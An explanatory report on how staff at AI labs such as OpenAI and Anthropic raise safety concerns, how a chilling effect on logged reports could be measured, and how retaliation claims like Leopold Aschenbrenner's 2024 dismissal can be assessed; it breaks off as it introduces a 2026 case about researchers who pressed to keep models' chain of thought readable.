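# Fear of retaliation in internal safety reporting at AI labs, and how to measure it

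## How staff raise safety concerns inside an AI lab, and where reports are lost

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models and decide, largely for themselves, when a model is safe enough to use or sell. The evidence behind those decisions is held inside the company, in test results, training logs and records of unexpected model behavior. Outsiders see only some of it, usually later. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin advocacy group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in 2025 that many of the risks will be visible only to insiders. A lab therefore depends on its own staff to raise concerns early, but some may keep quiet because they expect retaliation. It is hard to judge from outside a lab whether fear is reducing reports, and not much easier from inside, because much of what staff say about safety is never recorded.

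A *safety concern* is a worker's belief, correct or not, that a model, decision or practice could cause serious harm or breaks the lab's own safety commitments. It becomes an *internal report* when the worker tells someone in the organisation who has the power to act on it, and a *logged report* when someone enters it in a record that the organisation can later use to count reports. For example, two engineers who complain to each other over lunch about a rushed test each have a safety concern, but neither has made an internal report. If one of them tells the head of testing, that is an internal report, but it isn't a logged report until someone enters it in the record.

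Much of the talk about safety never gets past the first stage. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly quit over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that staff at several labs then discussed his comments in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and that some went on to urge top executives to pause development. Only the appeals to executives were internal reports in the sense used here.

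### The routes, and what each leaves behind

Most concerns presumably start in a conversation with a manager. This is quick, and the manager often knows the system in question, but there is no record unless the manager makes a note or passes the concern on. Objections raised in a launch review, where teams decide whether a model or feature is ready for release, may be recorded in the minutes or in comments on a shared document. These records are part of the launch file, so anyone counting reports would have to read the file to find them. Internal chat channels have the same problem on a larger scale, because warnings are mixed with questions and jokes, and the text is available only as long as the company keeps it.

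An anonymous reporting line leaves a better record, since each submission normally opens a case with a date and an outcome. Safety committees (senior staff or directors who review decisions about risk) usually keep minutes, but a concern tends to reach them only after someone else has judged it worth the committee's time. Concerns tend to reach the board of directors the same way, unless the lab lets staff report to it directly. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes one such direct route, an audit team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board and could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that senior management can capture such a team.

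More formal routes leave better records. A lab may still have good reasons to want staff to try informal routes first, and OpenAI tells its staff to do so.

### OpenAI's policy of January 2026

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Publication followed a public dispute over the company's exit agreements. The revised version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is dated 12 January and applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

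It has two categories, misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". The second covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. This is wider than the definition above because it sets no threshold of seriousness. Its examples range from noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, to biased or misleading outputs and features that could enable fraud. A count of all reports in this category would therefore combine very different kinds of concern.

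OpenAI expects staff to raise safety concerns through "normal business channels" before turning to the formal one. It considers these channels, meaning research discussions, product development and launches, the best place for concerns because judging them takes a lot of context. It asks staff to escalate good-faith concerns that discussion is failing to address. They may also escalate at any time if they are unsure how to raise something, feel uncomfortable with the normal channels or think the issue needs more attention. OpenAI advises those who simply disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, and says that if so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This advice is reasonable for a research company, where people disagree all the time, but a hesitant worker can also use it as a respectable reason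 to drop a concern.

Workers escalate a concern by going to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. In announcing the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) says the line has existed since April 2024 and is open around the clock. Workers can report anonymously, orally or in writing, and Compliance can write back without learning who they are. OpenAI also says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. However, the content of a report may narrow down who made it, for example if only three people ran the test it describes.

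Compliance tracks each concern, so an escalated concern should become a logged report. The team reviews it with subject-matter experts and may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are making it. Otherwise, the team can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". It aims to check whether the right decision-makers have enough information, not whether the worker was correct.

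OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and, absent extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. After some kinds of investigation, including those into retaliation and harassment, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated. The procedure for safety concerns has no deadlines and no follow-up about retaliation. The two categories can also overlap. Intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies count as misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed as a safety concern, so the same event might lead to an investigation or to a review depending on how the worker, or Compliance, labels it.

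*Retaliation* is harm done to a worker for raising a concern, ranging from dismissal to exclusion from projects. OpenAI defines it similarly, as any adverse action against someone for using its policy or any action meant to discourage others, including subtle forms such as a pattern of isolating a person. Workers who turn out to be mistaken are also protected, provided they reasonably believed the concern needed more attention. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management." Some such exclusion is unavoidable, because a company must be able to criticise poor work by someone who has also filed a report. But a bad review is also an easy way to punish someone, so the protection depends on how "honest" is judged. AIWI points out that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless the policies explicitly provide for them and the employment contract does not disclaim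 them.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made public

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025, after OpenAI had published its own. It covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. AIWI noted at the time that other misconduct fell under unpublished policies. Anthropic released an updated version to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

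Anthropic's commitments on record-keeping are more specific than OpenAI's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, lets staff report potential noncompliance by name or anonymously. They can choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive outside the reporting line of the officer in charge of the policy. If the report is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, documenting the report and the findings, and updating the board every quarter on all such reports, substantiated or not. A board member could in principle use these updates to track reports over time.

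The series would cover a narrow set of concerns. A worker who believes that Anthropic is following the RSP to the letter, but that the RSP is too weak, has no noncompliance to report. Anthropic lists two other channels for staff: an emergency alerting system for harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting improvements. This worker would probably use the forum, but the commitment to document reports and brief the board covers only noncompliance. So if OpenAI and Anthropic published their raw totals, comparing them would mean very little.

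Google DeepMind did not have its own public whistleblowing policy as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the institute's ratings of AI companies. Its parent, Google, has a code of conduct that sets out channels for raising concerns and includes a no-retaliation clause. In response to a survey by the institute, Google DeepMind cited that code and several internal policies that cover whistleblowing.

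### Regulators, the press and outside assessors

Reports to regulators or journalists should be counted separately from internal reports. OpenAI's policy lets staff report to government bodies without telling the company first, and gives the California Attorney General's hotline as an example. Talking to the press is much more restricted. The policy's appendix for the European Union says the law there may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for instance when an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time or when the danger to the public is imminent. In every location, OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

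Workers who report concerns internally can still face retaliation. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase a worker's risk. The figure does not establish that internal reporting is riskier. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, they will make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even when internal and external reporting are equally dangerous.

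Since October 2026, some lab staff have also been able to talk to outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. It also encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. OpenAI's arrangements with four assessors, announced in November, are more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases the company can choose which staff the assessors speak to. One of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently,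 according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

An assessor has no power to act inside the company, so a concern raised only with an assessor is not an internal report. The worker may still feel they have done their duty to speak up.

### Fear, punishment and giving up

*Perceived risk* is the harm a worker expects to suffer for reporting, whether or not the expectation is accurate, so it can rise even when no retaliation has occurred. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired warned in October 2026 of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. The company denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Colleagues who believed the researchers' account would have had reason to be more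 afraid even if OpenAI's account was true.

A *chilling effect* is a fall in reporting caused by perceived risk, while the number of problems worth reporting has not fallen. Reports may also drop because the models got safer, or because of *futility*, a worker's belief that reporting would change nothing, which silences even people who are not afraid. In a first-person account in Transformer, an AI news publication, someone who quit Google DeepMind over a classified Pentagon deal says that employees raised ethical concerns and the final deal contained no binding concessions to them. Futility might arise from such an experience. Not every objection to a military contract is a safety concern as defined here, but colleagues who watched the episode could conclude that reporting a safety concern would change nothing either.

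### Four links from staff to log

The number of logged reports in a year is the product of four quantities:

**logged reports = staff × share who notice a problem × share who raise it × share of those that reach the log**

Take a lab with 1,000 staff; all the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 20% of them notice a problem worth reporting during the year, so that 200 people have a safety concern. Half of the 200 raise it, which makes 100 internal reports, and 30% of those reach the log:

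1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 30

The arithmetic assumes one concern per person, so it counts a flaw that five people notice as five concerns. It still separates two losses. Of the 200 concerns, 100 never reached anyone with the power to act, and another 70 did but no one logged them. A manager may have fixed all 70 by the end of the week, in which case only the log entries are missing.

Suppose the log contains 20 reports the following year. A change in any one of the four links could cause this drop, even if the other three stayed the same.

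| Link that changed | Year 1 | Year 2 | Could it be a chilling effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 667 | No |
| Share who notice a problem | 20% | 13.3% | No |
| Share who raise it | 50% | 33.3% | Yes, if fear caused the change |
| Share of those that reach the log | 30% | 20% | No |

All of these changes are plausible. The staff figure changes with layoffs and with whether contractors are counted. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but they must take some misconduct reports to their own employer first. The share who notice depends on how many problems there are and who can see them. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its rule on who receives its fully unredacted Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some of the information. Such a restriction could reduce how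 many people could spot an error without making anyone more afraid. The share that reaches the log would fall if managers became better at settling concerns in conversation, which is what OpenAI hopes for in its policy.

A chilling effect can appear only in the share of staff who raise a concern, and a low share can have causes other than fear. Staff may have concluded that reporting is useless, or taken their concerns to an outside assessor instead. Some may not know the reporting channel exists. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies.

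A steady total is no more informative than a falling one. Suppose fear cuts the share of staff with a concern who raise it from 50% to 33.3%, while the lab grows from 1,000 to 1,500 staff. The log still shows 30 reports, but dividing by headcount reveals a drop from 3 reports per 100 staff to 2. Now suppose fear has the same effect but the lab stays at 1,000 staff and introduces a better intake form that year, raising the share of reports that reach the log from 30% to 45%. The total stays at 30 and the rate at 3 per 100, although the number of people who spoke up has fallen from 100 to 67.

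## Did fewer staff object in late 2024?

No public figure shows whether the number of safety objections logged by staff at AI labs fell, held steady or rose in late 2024. A usable count would have to name a lab, define an objection, and cover both late 2024 and an earlier period. No company statement, court exhibit, leaked document or staff survey now public meets those conditions. OpenAI spent much of 2024 in a public dispute over whether it had silenced its staff, and by August nearly half of its researchers on long-term risk had reportedly left, but these events don't establish that staff logged fewer objections.

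### The nearest things to a count

In August 2024, members of the US Congress wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the Integrity Line, the company's anonymous reporting channel (Senator Warren's office, 2024). They asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them and whether the company had penalised any of the employees involved. They set a deadline of 22 August. No answer with figures has become public, and no major lab has published outcome data of this kind since.

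Even a full answer would not have tested the claim. The line has no figures for late 2023 because it opened in spring 2024 (April according to OpenAI's website, March according to its July 2024 letter to senators). A total up to August would also have left out late 2024.

A week earlier, Grassley (2024), a senior Republican senator, had asked OpenAI how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities. That number would have covered a specific lab and period, but it would have counted requests to make disclosures to the government, not internal reports.

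Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave an impression of a decline when she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* quotes her as saying that when she joined in 2021 it was "common for people to talk about AGI and safety issues", and that OpenAI later became more focused on products. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.) Campbell was describing a change in conversation, not in reports, over about three years. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and their case depends on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

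Lists of known cases are a poor substitute because they include only concerns that became public. The Future of Life Institute keeps one for each major AI company. Its entries include a July 2025 leak from xAI about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations as training data. A lab's list could be empty because everyone reports internally or because nobody dares to speak.

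Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned study that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading labs, so staff certainly had something to report. The article was published in March 2024, too early to show whether fewer staff objected late that year.

### What 2024 does document

The public record for 2024 is mostly about OpenAI, and mostly about what people could say outside the company.

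Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he confirmed on the web forum LessWrong on 11 May that he had refused to sign the company's *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract in which a worker promises not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox that the terms barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the passage. People who refused to sign could lose vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

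Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, the provision should never have been in its documents and he had not known about it. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents suggesting that he and other executives had signed papers containing it. On 23 May the company told former staff that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the distress. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had similar terms. In July one of its co-founders wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

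These terms restricted what people could say in public after they left. As reported, the terms did not stop current employees from objecting to a manager or using the Integrity Line. But employees who knew that the company could threaten departing staff's shares might have been more careful while they still worked there.

Also in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just announced that they were leaving. NBC Los Angeles reported Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and Altman's response that he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more work to do. OpenAI moved some of the team to other groups. The closure is relevant to internal reports only because it affected who was left to make them.

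On 4 June came an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk;
- to set up an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent body;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
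- not to retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed.

The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", but their main complaint was that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". By their account, staff could still report internally, but the signatories doubted that this was enough, which is closer to a sense of futility than to fear.

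The list of signatories is better evidence about fear, at least fear of speaking publicly. Eight of the thirteen had already left the company they were writing about. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and the only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to the Integrity Line. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. TIME also quoted Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, who argued that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation."

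In July the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and enforces protections for people who report to it. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the complainants' lawyers, lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's employment agreements: the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, and staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves confidential, and waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the lawyers wrote on behalf of "one or more" whistleblowers, so the number of complainants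 is unknown.

The complaint is about speech to regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protects disclosures to any government agency and that it had already changed its departure process. Whether the SEC acted is not public.

Some OpenAI staff did object to a launch schedule in spring 2024. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post story reprinted by the Press Herald, reports that OpenAI's leaders went ahead with the May launch of the model GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o) despite employees' concerns about the time frame. A company representative had told the Post that OpenAI "squeezed" the safety testing into a week. OpenAI responded that it "didn't cut corners", though it said the launch had been stressful for its teams. Nobody has reported how many employees objected or whether anyone logged their objections.

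In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. He was talking about publication, and a researcher who cannot publish a worrying result can still take it to a manager, and may have more reason to. OpenAI again said that it was proud of its record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk.

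Limits on publishing came up again in October, when Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team he led. Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he thought some limits were reasonable for a company but that "for me the constraints have become too much." OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and the other members to existing teams. Meyer (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that independent work would give Brundage a wider impact, which the company was excited to follow.

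Closing the team could also mean that leaders hear fewer warnings from inside the company. Brundage's job was to advise executives and the board on how ready OpenAI was for AGI, and he says he had told them "a fair amount" about the gaps. But such advice may never have been logged as a concern, so a count of logged concerns might not change.

### If a log did show a fall

Suppose OpenAI's records became public and showed fewer safety objections in late 2024 than a year before. The timing would not fit well with fear, the explanation that the year's headlines suggest. OpenAI withdrew the exit terms in May 2024, so if those terms had been keeping current staff quiet, reports should have increased in the second half of the year.

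But fear can outlast the rule that caused it. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in February, told TIME in June that giving an interview might cost him equity worth millions, even though the company had told him it did not intend to enforce his agreement. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring, which may have worried colleagues whatever the reason. Neither case shows that anyone held back an internal report.

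There is somewhat better evidence that staff thought objecting was futile. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", and staff who had questioned the GPT-4o timetable saw the launch go ahead anyway. Brundage's case is ambiguous. He listed his advice to executives and the board under things he had accomplished, but someone who felt ignored might also stop advising. Both men left, however, and colleagues who stayed may have been more hopeful.

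Staff may also have had less to object to. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. Brundage described recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction. The timing of releases could matter more than these changes. Complaints about rushed testing tend to come just before a release, so a quarter with fewer releases would probably produce fewer complaints even if staff were just as willing to object.

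Some staff may have raised concerns in places where the company wasn't counting them. During 2024, OpenAI staff talked to reporters, signed a public letter and went to a regulator. Any of these steps might have replaced an internal report, or followed one that failed to resolve the concern. Staff can also switch channels within a lab. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists both an anonymous channel and a general forum. If staff took concerns to the forum instead of the anonymous channel, the number of reports in the anonymous channel would fall while the total stayed the same.

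Some objections from this period may never have been logged, which is a serious problem for any count. OpenAI's October 2024 policy limits its AI safety entry to violations of laws, regulations or company policies. Concerns about business or policy choices, which expressly include the "research and product roadmap or launches", go to whichever team is responsible for the subject. If an employee thinks a week is too short to test a model, but no rule sets a minimum, the policy does not treat the complaint as a report of misconduct and includes no instruction to log it. The best-documented internal objection of 2024 could therefore be missing from the log. The January 2026 policy has a much wider category for safety concerns, so a count spanning both versions would probably jump for that reason alone.

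The Integrity Line could also distort the trend, because a new reporting line may attract a backlog of old complaints in its first few months. If that happened here, reports would have peaked in spring or summer 2024 and fallen by the autumn, even if people felt just as safe as before.

### When the people who object leave

The departures alone could have caused a large fall in reports. By Kokotajlo's figures, the number of people working on AGI safety fell from 30 to 16. If each person filed two reports a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the total would fall from 60 to 32, or by 47%, even though everyone who stayed was as willing to report as before. The percentage would be the same for any assumed rate, because it depends only on the change in headcount.

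How much this would reduce the number of reports in the company-wide log depends on the share that came from that group. The total would fall by 47% if the group wrote all the reports, 23% if it wrote half, and about 5% if it wrote a tenth. The group's real share is not public, but it could well be large, since its job was to look for severe risks.

Dividing by headcount does not remove the effect. In another invented example, a lab of 1,000 people logs 100 reports a year, 60 from its 30 AGI safety staff and 40 from everyone else. Fourteen of the safety staff leave, and the lab replaces them with fourteen product engineers who file nothing in their first year. If the remaining staff report as often as before, the total falls to 72. Headcount is still 1,000, so the rate drops from 10 reports per 100 staff to 7.2, as it could if staff had become more afraid to report.

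Assuming an equal rate may understate the effect of the departures, because people who object a lot may also be more likely to resign. If the fourteen who left had each filed three reports a year and the sixteen who stayed had each filed one, the group's total would fall from 58 to 16, or by 72%. Alternatively, those who left might have given up on reporting early in 2024, months before they resigned, and their departure would then not have reduced the number of reports any further. In that case, a belief that reporting was futile would have caused first the drop in reports and later the resignations.

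Kokotajlo's figures are approximate. He had left in April and was describing a group with no formal boundary, and some of its members had moved to teams where they could do similar work. He also gave his estimate before the AGI Readiness team closed. The departures he described were spread over the year up to August, so they would affect a comparison of late 2024 with late 2023 much more than a comparison with the summer of 2024.

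### Records that would settle it for one lab

A lab could answer this question about its own staff using records it probably holds in some form. The records would need to cover at least mid-2023 to the end of 2024.

| Record | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Every case from the reporting line, Compliance, Legal and HR, with its date and original wording | Changed record-keeping |
| Comments and minutes from launch reviews, and messages in safety chat channels | Concerns moved to unlogged routes |
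| Dates on which staff joined and left each team, with a code in place of each reporter's name | Departure of the people who object most |
| Launch dates and known safety incidents, including those discovered later | Fewer problems |
| Staff surveys and exit interviews from the time | Fear and futility |

With the original wording, an assessor can ignore the lab's categories and apply one definition of an objection to the whole period. The codes let the assessor follow the same people over time. An outside party should hold the key to the codes, since staff may well stop writing reports if they learn that someone is analysing them by author. Anonymous reports cannot be traced to a person this way, so the assessor would have to count them separately.

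With those records, the assessor could look only at people the lab employed throughout. Suppose 400 such people filed 60 objections in the second half of 2023 and 35 in the second half of 2024 (invented figures, and a bigger drop than chance would usually produce). Departures could not explain that fall. If the definition of an objection was the same in both periods, the launches were similar in number and risk, and the review files and chat channels showed no matching rise in objections, the most likely remaining explanations would be fear and a belief that objecting was futile. The assessor could not tell these apart from the log alone and would need to know what staff were saying at the time about why they kept quiet.

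## Establishing whether retaliation took place

Staff may be afraid to report because a colleague was punished for reporting, or because they wrongly believe one was. To find out which, an assessor has to ask whether the lab retaliated in a particular case, and whether people who report generally fare worse than people who don't. A board member with full access to the files and a newspaper reader can investigate a particular case in the same way, though the reader will usually run out of evidence sooner.

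### Four steps for a single case

An investigator has to establish four things:

1. The worker raised a concern.
2. Whoever decided to act against the worker knew about it.
3. The worker then suffered some harm.
4. The concern was a cause of that harm.

For the first step, the useful date is when the worker first raised the concern with anyone in authority, which may be months before someone logged it.

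For the second step, the investigator has to trace who supplied the reasons for the decision as well as who approved it. A director who hasn't heard of the report might approve a dismissal based on a review by the manager whom the report criticised. The dismissal may still be retaliation, even though the director is innocent.

The third step is to check the order of events. If a worker's name was on a draft redundancy list before the worker raised any concern, the report cannot be the reason it was added.

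### The contributing-factor test

The fourth step is the hard one, because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for its decision. US law deals with this by dividing the burden of proof. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects workers at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The worker must show that the report was more likely than not a *contributing factor* in the employer's decision, meaning that it played some part, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer then has a defence if it can prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. Courts usually take this standard to mean that the claim is highly probable.

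The US Supreme Court examined this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* in February 2024. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had told his supervisor that colleagues on a trading desk were pressing him to skew his research. The supervisor had just given him a strong review but soon recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him, saying that it was cutting costs. The justices held unanimously that Murray did not have to prove that the bank acted with retaliatory intent. They also explained that the employer's defence depends on whether it would have kept an otherwise identical employee who had never complained. An employer therefore can't defend a dismissal just by showing that it had good grounds, since employers often have grounds that they choose not to use.

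The worker's burden is easy to meet, but the worker still has to show that the report actually affected the employer's decision. In 2025 an appeals court threw out Murray's jury verdict because the trial judge had let jurors count anything that "tended to affect" the decision.

Under these two burdens, a worker can win even if the employer would probably have dismissed them anyway. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 70% chance that a report played some part in a dismissal, and a 60% chance that the employer would have dismissed the worker without it (both figures are invented). The worker wins, because 60% is well short of highly probable. This is a reasonable rule for a court, since the employer holds most of the records and gaps in them should count against it. But if a lab counted every case that a worker would win, it would include some in which the report probably made no difference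 to the outcome. An assessor should therefore record separately whether the report played a part and whether the outcome would have been different without it.

Sarbanes-Oxley would not cover most safety concerns at an AI lab, because they have nothing to do with shareholders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies almost the same two-stage test to developers of the most advanced models. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that they are disclosing a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They must also make the disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Disclosures to outside evaluators are not covered. A worker could therefore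 suffer retaliation as defined here and have no claim under the act.

### Lost projects and cooler reviews

Unlike a dismissal, which has a date and usually a stated reason, much retaliation would have neither. A manager can stop inviting someone to planning meetings, give the best project to a colleague, or write a slightly cooler review than last year's. An AI lab can also cut a researcher's computing budget or access to unreleased models, and cite scarcity or security. Subtle treatment of this kind is hard to prove, even though OpenAI's policy counts it as retaliation.

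The harm from retaliation may be too small to notice in any one instance, and people often don't learn about the meetings they were left out of. Courts do not require a loss of pay. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld a retaliation claim by Sheila White, a railway worker whose employer moved her from driving a forklift to heavier track work after she complained of sex discrimination. The justices asked whether the treatment might have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. But a researcher whose manager gradually stops asking for advice has no clear event like White's reassignment to point to.

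Showing that the report caused the treatment is harder still. Managers assign projects at their own discretion and seldom write down why, so they can easily give a plausible reason afterwards. Sometimes the stated reason is really a description of the report, as when a manager sincerely marks someone down for "collaboration" because that person delayed a launch by raising a safety problem. The investigator should ask for the specific incidents behind the rating and check whether the report is one of them.

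Ratings also go up and down without any retaliation. Suppose a researcher drops from "exceeds expectations" to "meets expectations" after raising a concern, at a lab where a quarter of people with the higher rating drop in any review cycle. The researcher's drop is unremarkable. But if 40 people with the higher rating raised concerns and 20 of them dropped, when 10 would be normal, chance would be a poor explanation. Even then, nobody could tell from the ratings which of the 20 had been treated unfairly. (These figures are invented too.)

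### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security as too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and sent it to board members after a security incident. HR then gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned again. The leak, he said, was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside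 researchers for feedback. He disputed that it contained anything sensitive, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he considered it benign.

In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi wrote that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after the interview, and cautioned that readers were hearing only one side. In July the company told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". It said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security.

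The first three steps are fairly easy to establish. A warning that outsiders could steal a lab's model secrets is a safety concern, and the board had the power to act on it. OpenAI acknowledged in its reply that Aschenbrenner raised concerns, and nobody disputes that he was dismissed. The fourth step, whether his memo contributed to the dismissal, depends heavily on what someone said in one meeting. If a person speaking for OpenAI did tell him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo, it was a contributing factor by any reading. That would also damage the company's defence, because it would mean that an employee who had shared the same document but written no memo would have kept his job. If nobody said it, the evidence of retaliation is much weaker, because he was fired after an investigation into leaks as well as after going to the board.

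Izmailov's dismissal would support OpenAI's claim that it fires people for leaks if he had leaked something similar and had never criticised the company's security, but there is no public information on either point.

Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign a staff letter in November 2023 demanding that the board resign and bring back Sam Altman, whom it had just removed as chief executive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Cullen O'Keefe also appear not to have. All three left in 2024, but there is no report that OpenAI fired any of them, so refusing to sign probably wasn't enough on its own to get someone fired. If OpenAI did fire Aschenbrenner for refusing, that would be punishment for disloyalty, not for raising a safety concern.

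An investigator would want to read the shared document, the memo, the written warning, the findings of the leak inquiry and any notes of the dismissal meeting, none of which is public. Aschenbrenner's public account is specific and, if true, describes retaliation, but OpenAI flatly denies its central claim.

### Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, October 2026

The more recent case involves three safety researchers who had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' *chain of thought* readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and researchers use it to catch misbehaviour. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

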